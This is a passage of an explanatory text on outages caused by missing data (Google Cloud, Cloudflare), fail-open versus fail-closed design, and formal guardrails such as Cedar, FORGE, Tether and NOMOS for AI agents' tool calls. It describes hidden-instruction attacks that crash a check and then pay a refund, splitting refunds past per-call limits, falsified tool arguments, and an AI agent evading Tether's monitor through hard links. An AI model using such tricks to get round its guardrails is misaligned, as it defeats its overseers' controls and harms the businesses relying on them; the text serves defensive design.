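In the refund example, missing data let a payment through while the policy engine kept running, but missing data can also crash the engine. On 12 June 2025, blank fields in a policy crashed the program that checks requests to Google Cloud, and customers around the world had trouble using its services for up to three hours. Later that year, two configuration changes caused similar outages at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites.

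### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Customers use Google Cloud by sending it requests, for example to read a file or start a server. A program called Service Control checks these requests against policies and quotas, which limit how much each customer may use. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own policy database. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report, which gives the following sequence (in Pacific time):

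1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released the new version region by region, but no policy used the new check yet, so its code never ran.
2. At about 10:45 on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database.
3. The change spread to every region within seconds.
4. In each region, Service Control read the policy and ran the new code for the first time. The code tried to use a value that didn't exist and had no way of handling the error, so Service Control crashed.
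5. Service Control restarted and crashed again, over and over.

Requests that needed Service Control's approval came back with errors, so the effect was the same as failing closed. Google's preliminary report (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products and ten affected office products, including Gmail. Servers already running kept running, presumably because they didn't need a new approval.

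Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had released the new check with an off switch, which they called a red button, and within 40 minutes they had used it to turn the check off everywhere. But by the times in the preliminary report, most regions recovered about two hours after the start, and the last, us-central1, after three. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, reported in its *Incident Review* (2025) that its own services were disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes.

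The delay in us-central1 happened because many copies of Service Control restarted at the same time and overloaded the policy database. Service Control lacked the usual protection, randomised exponential backoff, which spreads out repeated attempts. In a common version, a program that has failed *k* times waits a random time between 0 and *b* × 2^*k* seconds before it tries again, where *b* is a short starting interval. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so the first notice to customers came about an hour late.

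Google believes a feature flag would have caught the problem in testing. A flag lets engineers turn on a new feature for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own. But if Google had finished turning the feature on for all customers before 12 June, a policy with blank fields could still have crashed every region.

In *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, Congdon (2025) suggests that the gradual release may have given the engineers false confidence, since they may not have known that the new code wasn't running. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) notes that Google doesn't explain what the new checks were for, or why the feature had a red button but no flag.

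After the outage, Google froze changes to Service Control. It promised to roll out policy data gradually, put new features in critical programs behind flags, handle errors better and add backoff. It also promised to divide Service Control into modules that fail open. Google doesn't seem to have publicly reported finishing this work.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management gives each request a score that indicates whether it comes from a person or a program, and customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. A machine-learning model computes the score from the request features listed in a file. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of this file, which went out to all of Cloudflare's servers.

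In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see the details of a second set of tables. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which set to read, so it began returning duplicates. The file grew past the software's limit of 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, and doubling that gives only about 120, so the post-mortem leaves part of the growth unexplained.

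Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that passes traffic to their websites. The new proxy could not handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing. The effect of a fallback value depends on the rules that use it, as with the fallback spending limit in Rego.

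The permission change was rolled out gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on, so at first the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack. They then stopped distributing new files and restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the errors began, and all services were back at 17:06.

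### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

The December outage began when Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its web firewall inspects the contents of requests, and engineers were gradually raising the amount it could hold for inspection from 128 KB to 1 MB. When they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, they turned the tool off using a system that updates every server within seconds.

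The firewall reached the tool's test rules through a rule with the action "execute", which tells it to evaluate another set of rules. According to Cloudflare's December post-mortem (2025), engineers disabled that rule with a killswitch, an emergency control for rules that cause problems. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to store the results in an object called `rule_result.execute`, which didn't exist because the rule hadn't run. The old proxy was written in Lua, which, unlike Rego, raises an error when an object is missing, so the visitor's request failed.

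The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug had been in the code for years, but nobody had used the killswitch on an "execute" rule before. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports killswitches and notes that this one had helped in earlier incidents. The switch that ended Google's outage was also an emergency control. Teams need such controls but should test them on every kind of rule before an emergency.

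### Four shared causes

| | Google, June | Cloudflare, November | Cloudflare, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that changed | A quota policy with blank fields | A feature file with duplicates | A setting that disabled test rules |
| Rollout of that data | Worldwide within seconds | To all servers, every few minutes | To all servers within seconds |
| Code that met a new situation | The quota check added in May | The check on the file's size | The handling of a skipped "execute" rule |
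| Error nobody had handled | A missing value | A file over the limit | A missing object |

Both companies already released software in stages. Google released the new version of Service Control region by region but sent the policy everywhere at once. Cloudflare took care with its database permissions but not with the file that depended on them, and in December it staged the larger buffer but not the killswitch. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the December outage, acknowledges that the company handled software and configuration differently. New software went to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, with an automatic rollback if something went wrong, while configuration changes reached 90% of servers within seconds.

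Data can determine which parts of a program run, though there are reasons to treat it differently from code. Changing a value seems less risky, and speed matters when attackers keep changing their methods. Service Control's new code was harmless for two weeks, until a policy made it run, so a gradual release of the program tested everything except the new feature. To test that feature, Google would have needed to load a policy that used it, and then another with the fields left blank.

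A program with more careful error handling could have kept running despite the bad data. In November, Cloudflare's proxy could have rejected the oversized file and kept the previous one. There is weaker evidence of a missed test in that case, because Cloudflare doesn't say whether it had ever tried a file over the limit. But the file had always had a fixed size, so an oversized one was probably new.

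### What Cloudflare has changed

Cloudflare's *code orange fail small complete* (spring 2026) reports that the company has finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, watches for problems and automatically reverses the change if it finds any. Cloudflare says most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

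Cloudflare has also set up backup ways for staff to get into 18 key services during an outage, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. In both outages, the company's own security systems had kept engineers from tools they needed. AI reviewers now check code changes against engineering rules, one of which bans the command that crashed the new proxy in November. Cloudflare argues that such rules would have stopped both outages before release. But the December bug was in code written years earlier, so the rules would have caught it only if they had existed then or if the reviewers had examined old code as well as new changes.

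The repair programme itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how engineers automated the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers bring to Cloudflare. A cleanup task was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the parameter `pending_delete` without a value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, and the task began deleting them.

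Because the task worked through the list gradually, an engineer was able to stop it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks were offline. Nothing stopped the task automatically, and Tuber and Trumic propose a circuit breaker that halts changes when they are too fast or too broad. No program crashed in this case, but the server read a blank value as the widest possible request, which is a particularly dangerous way to handle missing data in a permission system.

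A staged rollout catches a bad policy only if the policy causes a visible problem at an early stage. Suppose a company sends a new policy to 1% of its servers and waits ten minutes before continuing. If the policy crashes the engine, the company will see errors before the policy reaches the other 99%. But a policy that accidentally allows refunds of any size produces no errors, so it will probably pass every stage. To catch that mistake, the company could have the engine evaluate the old and new policies on the same requests and show a reviewer every decision that differs.

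Staging also delays urgent bans. A company that has just learned of an attack may not want to spend an hour rolling out the rule that blocks it. It could keep a fast route for such rules, but the killswitch involved in December's outage, which was meant only to switch something off, also used a fast route.

### Failing closed, open or stale

When a check breaks down, failing closed stops legitimate traffic and failing open removes the protection. Cloudflare's services did both in November. Its login service, Access, refused most new logins, which kept unauthenticated users out of protected applications but also locked out authorized employees. Its email service lost a source of information about senders and kept delivering mail with a less accurate spam filter. Cloudflare reports that the weaker filter caused no critical harm to customers.

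Failing closed can also push people to remove the protection. A company that routes traffic around Cloudflare to restore its website also loses Cloudflare's firewall. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including what emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them, and whether anyone planned to undo them. If nobody does, the result is the same kind of drift as with the forgotten firewall rule.

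Google has chosen to let Service Control fail open, and Congdon thinks this is wise for a system that can take down so much else. Failing open is easy to defend for quotas, since the worst result is probably that some customers use too much for an hour. But Service Control belongs to a system that also checks whether requests are authorised. If that check failed open, strangers might be able to read customers' data. Google doesn't specify which checks will fail open, though dividing Service Control into modules would let it treat them differently.

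When a Cloudflare service can't read its new configuration, it now keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, the service fails open or closed, depending on which Cloudflare judged better for that case. This would have helped in June and November, when older data was available and worked. But old rules may grant access that somebody has since withdrawn. If John leaves the company and the service can't read the update removing his permission, his login can still be used to pay refunds. A limit on the age of the old rules would reduce this risk.

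Failing stale also depends on recognising bad data. A policy that is well formed but wrong will simply replace the good one.

### The Kubernetes setting

Kubernetes makes the choice explicit in a single field. An admission webhook is an outside program that Kubernetes consults before it accepts a change to a cluster. The field `failurePolicy` determines what happens if the webhook returns an error or takes too long:

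```
failurePolicy: Fail    # the default; "Ignore" fails open
timeoutSeconds: 10     # the default; 1 to 30 allowed
```

With `Fail`, Kubernetes rejects the change, while with `Ignore` it proceeds as though the webhook didn't exist. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* and the current *Admission Webhook Good Practices* both give `Fail` as the default. An early design proposal, *dynamic admission control configuration*, had `Ignore` as the default.

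Operators have to check the setting on each webhook to know how their cluster behaves, because software that installs a webhook can override the official default. Gatekeeper 3.17 sets the value to `Ignore`, as described earlier. According to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, so does version 2.13 of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program run.

The field also covers only failed calls, so even with `Fail`, a webhook can approve a change because a Rego rule was undefined.

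With `Fail`, a cluster can deadlock. The Kubernetes documentation warns about two webhooks that check each other's programs. If both go down together, neither can restart, because each needs the other's approval. Operators can avoid this by excluding the webhooks' own programs from the checks. They can also let a few authorised people bypass a webhook in an emergency.

One example in the Kubernetes documentation divides requests between two webhooks. Changes to access permissions go to a webhook set to `Fail`, with an emergency bypass, and most other changes go to one set to `Ignore`. An outage then blocks changes to access permissions but lets everyday work continue.

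The Kubernetes developers also recommend letting webhooks that modify requests fail open, with a separate check on the result. Suppose a webhook adds a memory limit to any program that lacks one, and a separate check rejects programs without a limit. If the webhook fails open during an outage, programs that already have a limit can still start, and the check stops the rest. This works only if the check keeps running. Kubernetes can evaluate simple rules without calling a separate server, and its developers recommend this where possible.

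### A guardrail service for agents

Suppose a company runs hundreds of agents, and every tool call needs approval from one central guardrail service. If the service goes down, the agents all stop at once if their harnesses fail closed, or all run unchecked if they fail open. Even a formally verified engine can be unreachable. The cases above concern cloud services, so applying them to agents is an inference.

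The costs can be compared roughly. Let *p* be the share of calls that the rules would have denied, *H* the average harm from running one of those, and *D* the average cost of delaying a legitimate call. For each call during an outage, failing open costs *pH* on average and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Failing closed is better when

*H* / *D* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

If the rules would deny 1% of calls, the right-hand side is 99. A wrongful refund of $900 is 450 times as costly as a delay that costs the shop $2. That ratio is above 99, so refunds should fail closed. Looking up a product's price does almost no harm, so it can fail open.

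The formula assumes that *p* stays the same during an outage, which may not be true if an attacker can cause one. For example, an agent might read a web page with hidden instructions to crash the check with a malformed tool call, then pay a refund while the check is down. The harness should therefore refuse any call that makes the engine fail, even if it allows calls during a general outage.

Costs also depend on whether an action can wait. The company could sort its agents' actions in advance:

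| Action | If the guardrail service is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Hold until the service returns | The customer loses little by waiting, and the money may be hard to recover. |
| Delete old records | Hold until the service returns | Deletion may be permanent, and it is rarely urgent. |
| Look up a product's price | Allow | The information is public. |
| Disable a stolen access key | Allow for one key, then alert a person | The thief can use the key until somebody disables it. |
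| Restart a shop's database after maintenance | Allow for that database only | The shop is closed until the database is back. |

The last two need narrow rules, because an agent that can disable any key could lock out the whole company. The harness should store these rules itself, so that they work without the central service. Somebody should also test them regularly with the service switched off, or they will run for the first time in an emergency.

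Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If the agent has taken the database offline and the guardrail service then fails, holding every further call prevents the restart and keeps the shop closed. The harness could request approval for the whole sequence, including the restart, before the first step.

The harness should also tell the model whether a rule denied the call or the service was unavailable, a difference Kubernetes records in its metrics. A model told that the service is down can wait instead of trying to do the same thing another way. The harness should control the retries and space them at random intervals, or hundreds of agents could overload the service as it restarts, as happened to Google's database in us-central1.

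A repair agent can't restart a failed guardrail service if it first needs that service's approval, so a person needs a way to authorise the restart directly.

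## Cedar: what formal analysis of a policy proves

Formal analysis of a policy can cover every possible request, while tests cover only the requests that somebody thought to try. The analysis turns the policy into a logical formula, and a program called a solver works out what the formula allows. AWS has long analyzed its own cloud's access policies this way, using a tool called Zelkova that its engineers described in 2018. Neha Rungta of AWS titled a 2022 paper about this work *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can handle numbers and text as well as true and false values. AWS later designed the policy language Cedar to suit this kind of analysis.

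### Comparing two versions of the refund rule

In the refund example, only John may pay refunds, and only under $500. If *u* is the username and *a* is the amount, the rule allows a request when this formula is true:

*old*(*u*, *a*) = (*u* = John) ∧ (*a* < 500)

Suppose the shop hires Mary and wants to give her the same limit. Somebody changes the condition to this (in simplified notation):

```
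username == "John" || username == "Mary" && amount < 500
```

Cedar groups `&&` (and) before `||` (or), so the limit now applies only to Mary:

*new*(*u*, *a*) = (*u* = John) ∨ ((*u* = Mary) ∧ (*a* < 500))

Before accepting the change, a reviewer can check whether the new rule allows any request that the old one refuses. The solver looks for values of *u* and *a* that make *new* ∧ ¬*old* true.

1. If *u* is Mary, the old rule refuses everything and the new rule allows any amount under 500. A $20 refund by Mary is a solution, and the shop intended it.
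2. If *u* is John, the new rule allows any amount, while the old rule refuses 500 and above. A $900 refund by John is also a solution, and nobody intended it.
3. If *u* is anyone else, both rules refuse, so there is no solution.

A solver needs to find only one solution, and it may return Mary's $20 refund. A reviewer who expected that refund could approve the change without seeing John's $900 refund. The reviewer should therefore add *u* ≠ Mary to the formula to exclude the intended change, then run the query again. The only solutions left are refunds by John of $500 or more, so the solver has to return one of those. Once somebody adds the missing brackets, the same query has no solution, which proves that nobody except Mary has gained any permission, whatever the username or amount.

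Swapping the two versions in the query finds permissions that a change takes away. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a to-do list application, in which a developer merges two rules and the solver finds an intern who can no longer see his own lists. If neither query has a solution, the two versions are equivalent.

The solver also searches over the data that a rule reads, such as who belongs to which team, so the answer doesn't depend on the current data. Many programming languages are too flexible for this kind of analysis, but Cedar leaves out general loops. Cutler and colleagues designed its translation into formulas to be sound, complete and decidable. If the solver finds no counterexample, none exists; any counterexample it does find is real; and it can always reach an answer in principle. On their example applications, translating and solving took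 75 milliseconds on average.

### A proved model and tested code

An analysis of the formula helps only if the running engine follows the same rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote the central parts of Cedar twice, first as a model in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and again as production code in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines, and the Rust code for the same parts has about 11,600.

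The team proved seven properties of the model, including that a matching `forbid` rule always wins, that a request is refused unless some `permit` rule matches, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The longest proof concerns the validator, which checks rules against a schema of users, actions, resources and their attributes before anyone uses them. The validator catches misspelled attributes, comparisons between the wrong types, and rules that read an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. The proof shows that a rule the validator accepts will never cause a type error, provided the data and requests match the schema.

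These proofs don't cover the Rust code. To check that the code matches the Lean model, the team runs millions of randomly generated policies and requests through both and looks for different answers. They also test parts that have no Lean model, such as the parser, which reads the text of a policy. Each test runs for six hours a day.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 | The validator could run forever. |
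| Comparing the Rust engine with the model | 6 | Rust accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, and the model didn't. |
| Comparing the Rust validator with the model | 4 | Rust rejected some valid policies. |
| Printing a policy and reading it back | 6 | Printed policies sometimes lacked the brackets around a negation. |
| Formatting a policy and reading it back | 2 | Comments disappeared. |
| Running accepted policies to look for type errors | 3 | The validator ignored part of some type names. |

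Some of the errors were in the model. For instance, it rejected `::`, which is a valid internet address. Comparing a model with independently written code can sometimes show that the model describes the wrong behaviour, which a proof about the model can't do.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. The most worrying was in the Rust engine's `in` operation, which decides whether a user belongs to a group. A mistake there could give someone an administrator's access or take it away. The tests had never generated an input that triggered the bug, and the team fixed it before releasing Cedar as open source. The production engine is very well tested, but it isn't proved correct.

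### What happens when a rule raises an error

If Cedar can't evaluate a rule, it reaches the same decision as if the rule didn't exist, according to a comment in its engine's source code. Cedar's security guide calls this "skip-on-error". It is the engine's only error-handling mode, although the developers debated others.

Cedar skips any rule that raises an error. Skipping a `permit` rule is safe because it can only remove a permission, but skipping a `forbid` rule removes a ban. The cloud-computing blog One Cloud Please gives an example in which one rule permits connections generally and another forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. The application sets that value to true for calls from the administrators' network, but omits it for other calls instead of setting it to false. When a call comes from outside that network, the `forbid`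 rule raises an error, Cedar skips it, and the `permit` rule allows the connection.

Undefined values in Rego have a similar effect, but Cedar reports the error alongside its decision. An application that reads only the decision will still miss the error. But treating every error as a denial could let one faulty rule block every request it applied to.

The refund tool described earlier pays back the whole order when a call gives no amount. The table shows what Cedar decides about such a call under four policies. In the last three, a separate rule permits all refunds.

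| Rule that sets the limit | Decision when the amount is missing |
|---|---|
| `permit` when `amount <= 500` | Denied, because the rule is skipped and nothing else permits the call |
| `forbid` when `amount > 500` | Allowed, because the rule is skipped |
| `forbid` when `has amount && amount > 500` | Allowed, because the condition is false |
| `forbid` unless `has amount && amount <= 500` | Denied, because the exception doesn't apply |

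If the schema marks the amount as optional, the validator rejects the first two rules because neither checks that the amount exists. An author might add that check to the second rule, which produces the third. The validator accepts the third rule, but the refund still goes through. Only the fourth rule blocks it. The third and fourth rules differ in meaning, so an author has to find the difference with a test or by using a solver to check whether the policy allows any call without an amount.

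If the schema marks the amount as required and a call arrives without it, the validator's guarantee no longer applies. Something else has to reject requests that don't match the schema before Cedar evaluates them.

### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

AWS's AgentCore service applies Cedar to agents' tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code, as in the refund example. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announced in March that the feature had left its trial phase and was available in thirteen regions. The gateway can't block actions that bypass it, such as a direct connection from the agent's own code.

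According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, every policy must pass validation against a schema that AgentCore generates from the gateway's list of tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes further checks by a solver, both when a developer has a language model draft a policy from English and when a team attaches policies to a gateway. The solver checks for rules that can never match, such as one requiring a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, and rules that always match, such as one that allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100.

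At the second point, the solver examines all the rules together. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they block every refund to a gold customer. When the analysis finds such an error, AgentCore does not attach the policies and reports the reason.

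Teams can also use an open-source command-line tool to compare an old policy with a new one. In AWS's example, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and an author adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders above 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, because the new condition narrows the exception, whereas adding a condition usually makes a rule stricter. The tool reports that the new policy is "more permissive" for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

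The gateway also hides tools that the policy would always deny. AWS argues that this prevents an agent from trying to call them. A model could still guess a hidden tool's name, but the gateway would deny the call.

Cedar evaluates each call separately, so an agent could split a $900 refund into two payments of $450. AWS's current documentation describes a second language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier calls. A Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer. It can also keep a running total under a budget, which would stop the second payment. These rules cover one session, so a company that wants a limit per customer across conversations needs to keep the total somewhere else.

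### Engines that follow a sequence of calls

Four systems from 2026 look beyond the single call in different ways.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language. One of them blocks emails that could leak data:

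```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action if it sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Two further rules pass the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels along, so an email that depends on a summary of a document inherits the document's labels. If an agent reads a supplier's document containing hidden instructions, then opens a secret file and tries to email an outsider, the email carries both labels and FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow the same email if the agent had read only public documents.

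*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' shell commands against a policy. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back network requests. It records what the command asks the operating system to do, from which it infers actions such as "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all of these actions, Tether applies the changes. Otherwise, it discards them. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, because the copy passed the "sensitive" label to the report.

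*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies what happens when a team changes permissions that an agent uses up. In its example, Agenra tries two permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A, so an agent can delete A and then B. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can't then delete B because the remaining permission covers only A. However, the agent can now delete A twice.

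Comparing single requests would have shown the new policy to be more permissive, which it is for the first call in a task. Agenra instead checks whether every complete workflow that succeeded under the old permissions still succeeds under the new ones. It shows that whenever the old policy had enough budget for a call, the new one did too, and that this remains true after the call is deducted from both budgets.

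*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a short-lived signed token for each approved call. Its policies can require one permission before another, or ban two from being held together, and a static analyser checks these rules before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser checked all 28 pairs and found no way for an agent to hold access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. It also found that no agent could use `delete_customer`, because that permission's requirement and exclusion rules conflicted.

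| System | Theorem or check | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | If the policy denies an action, the action never runs. | FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records events and their dependencies faithfully. |
| Tether | Seven safety properties of one 24-rule policy hold for action sequences of any length (proved in Lean). | Tether infers the right actions from the operating system's record. |
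| Agenra | A change that passes the check preserves every old workflow it covers (proved in Lean). | Calls run one at a time, outside services respond identically under both policies, and the Python code around the Lean core is correct. |
| AgentCap | The analyser looks for unsafe pairs of permissions and impossible workflows (a check, not a theorem). | The policy and its labels for trusted data are correct. |

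### How well the engines performed

FORGE and AgentCap were both tested on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. AgentCap cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero, and completion of ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Suresh and Gao fixed their policies before the test, which makes the result more convincing, but they ran each condition only once. The two systems' figures aren't directly comparable because the models and baselines differed.

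Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its main test and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. That test included only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues had also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so the figures may overstate its performance. A separate experiment, in which an AI agent tried to get past the monitor, found real gaps. An early version missed hard links, which give a file a second name. The attacker's success rate on ten tasks fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

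In a collection of 51 policy changes, Agenra approved all 21 that preserved every old workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. Two of the approved changes widened what a permission covered and violated a separate safety specification, so approval doesn't mean that a change is safe. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the collection themselves, so it doesn't show how common broken workflows are. They also tested a real change, in which the open-source app builder Dyad raised its free-message quota from five to ten. Agenra certified it, but only for successful messages within one quota period, because Dyad gives back quota when a message fails and Agenra doesn't.

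### The case for formal guardrails

A formal guardrail restricts the model to the calls that the policy permits, even if an attacker has taken complete control of the model through hidden instructions. A prompt or a second model acting as a judge can't guarantee this, because the attacker may manipulate the judge too.

Sistla and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, on the same runs as Tether. It blocked 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy in writing, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but fewer attacks (89.2%), partly because it applied the list of approved addresses inconsistently. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run. The choice of runs favours Tether, but the inconsistency would be a problem on any set of runs. A failure in Tether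 has a definite cause, such as the hard links, and a programmer can fix it permanently.

Formal checks are also fast. In FORGE's customer-service tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond, so a company can check every call. It can have a solver compare policies before every change as well.

Unlike a formal monitor, the judge can consider what an action means. Sistla and colleagues estimated that, among the runs outside Tether's main test, 28% in one benchmark and 22% in the other required an understanding of content that no formal monitor has. For example, an agent might add a back door to a program it has permission to edit. This breaks no rule about files or networks, because the agent reads and writes only permitted files. A company that can afford both should run the judge after the formal rules, so that it can block further calls but can't permit one that the rules deny.

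### What no proof covers

A proof can show that a policy has a stated property, but someone still has to state the right property. The refund rule from AWS wrongly refuses refunds of exactly $500, yet it would pass AgentCore's checks for rules that always or never match, because it matches some requests and not others. A solver could find the error if someone specified how the rule should treat a $500 refund, but a person who had misread the requirement would probably repeat the mistake in that specification.

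Shivakumar and colleagues found such gaps in their own policy for an agent that sends a report to a customer named Alice. The first version let the agent send her any public text, even text unrelated to the report. They then required the message to come from the step that removes private fields. An attacker's text could still go through that step and reach Alice, so they needed another rule about the step's input. Agenra would have enforced each version correctly. AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o included similar omissions, such as arguments that the policy writers hadn't thought to protect.

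A policy can also fail because the data it checks is false. AWS distinguishes facts from a user's login token, which the model can't change, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes. One of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the date comes from the tool call. If the model supplies last week's date for a year-old order, the rule doesn't block the refund. To prevent this, the shop would have to look up the date in its own records. The $500 limit has the same weakness, because it doesn't compare the refund with what the customer paid. A customer who paid $40 could receive $400.

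A correct rule can produce a wrong decision even when its data is trustworthy. In an example from Cedar's security guide, an employee called Alice leaves, and a new Alice joins and receives the same username. Any remaining rule that names `alice` now gives the new employee her predecessor's access. The guide therefore recommends permanent identifiers that are never reused.

A policy that controls tools by name relies on each tool doing only what is in its description. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this by registering a batch tool without declaring all of its effects. Agenra checked the declared effects and approved the call, and the tool then deleted something that no permission covered. Cedar has the same limitation at a gateway, where it can evaluate a tool's name and arguments but not what the tool's code does.

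Tether narrows this gap by monitoring what a command actually does, but this causes some false alarms. For example, a search through every file on a machine also opens the secret ones, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them. It also can't follow data through a database or a program that keeps running in the background. It can block those operations, but many agents need them for ordinary work.

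## NOMOS and other translators from written policy to executable rules

Companies usually write their rules in prose for employees to follow. Before an agent's harness can enforce them, somebody has to translate them into rules that a program can evaluate. Language models can now do much of this work, but they can produce a rule that is valid and consistent with every other rule, yet differs from what the policy's writer meant. Neither a compiler nor a solver will detect this error.

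### One airline rule, from sentence to gate

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that turns a written policy into a gate, which allows or blocks each tool call. They tested it on a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The benchmark's airline policy, printed in *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS handles it in four passes:

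1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. EXTRACT gives each clause to a language model, which proposes rules. The model has to pick each rule's condition, called a predicate, from a fixed list that a person wrote beforehand. Here it picks `cabin_is_basic_economy` and applies it to the tool `update_reservation_flights`. NOMOS runs this pass five times and keeps the rules that most runs agree on.
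3. RESOLVE checks the proposal without a language model. The predicate is on the list, the tool exists, and the tool takes a `reservation_id`, which the predicate needs. No other rule demands a contradictory status for the same tool.
4. MATERIALIZE writes the rule to a file as AIR-AUTO-FBD-03, together with its source sentence.

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a later flight. The agent looks up the reservation, and the gate records the cabin class from the tool's output. When the agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, the gate blocks the call and returns the rule's name and sentence, so the agent can try something else.

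The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so if hidden instructions lead the agent to claim that the user approved a payment, the claim has no effect. But a rule that forbids a call under some condition lets the call through when the gate has no record of that condition, like the shop's deny rule in Rego. NOMOS therefore prefers approval rules that require a recorded fact before the call can run.

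### Proposals that could not work

The model made 79 proposals for the airline policy over the five runs. RESOLVE repaired or rejected 29 of them, and ten rules remained after NOMOS merged duplicates. For the benchmark's retail policy, 53 proposals became five rules. The rejected proposals typically used a real tool in a rule that couldn't work, and none named an invented tool.

For example, the retail policy requires agents to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. RESOLVE removed those two tools from the rule. In a separate experiment with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

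NOMOS's deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it misses a pair of rules that each block the tool the other one needs. Contradictory rules cause a different problem. If one rule requires an order to be pending and another requires it to be delivered, a tool subject to both could never run. NOMOS handles this by detaching both rules from the tool when it loads the file, so the tool can run with neither rule enforced.

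### Valid, consistent and wrong

AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 passes every check but is still wrong. A few lines further down, the airline's policy lets all customers, including those in basic economy, change cabin if they keep their flights. The agent uses the same tool to change flights and cabins, so the rule also blocks permitted upgrades.

Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over successful conversations from an agent that had no gate. This rule would have refused 15 calls, all attempts to change only the cabin. They counted four of these as wrongful refusals. In the other 11, a judge model found a different problem, such as how the agent had presented the price. In a wider comparison, Yu and colleagues' hand-written reference rules agreed with all 228 airline refusals, but those rules contain the same mistake, so the comparison couldn't reveal it.

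NOMOS did worse on a telecom policy used during development. One clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS turned it into a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, the reverse of what the clause meant, and RESOLVE did not detect the error. Replay exposed it because the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

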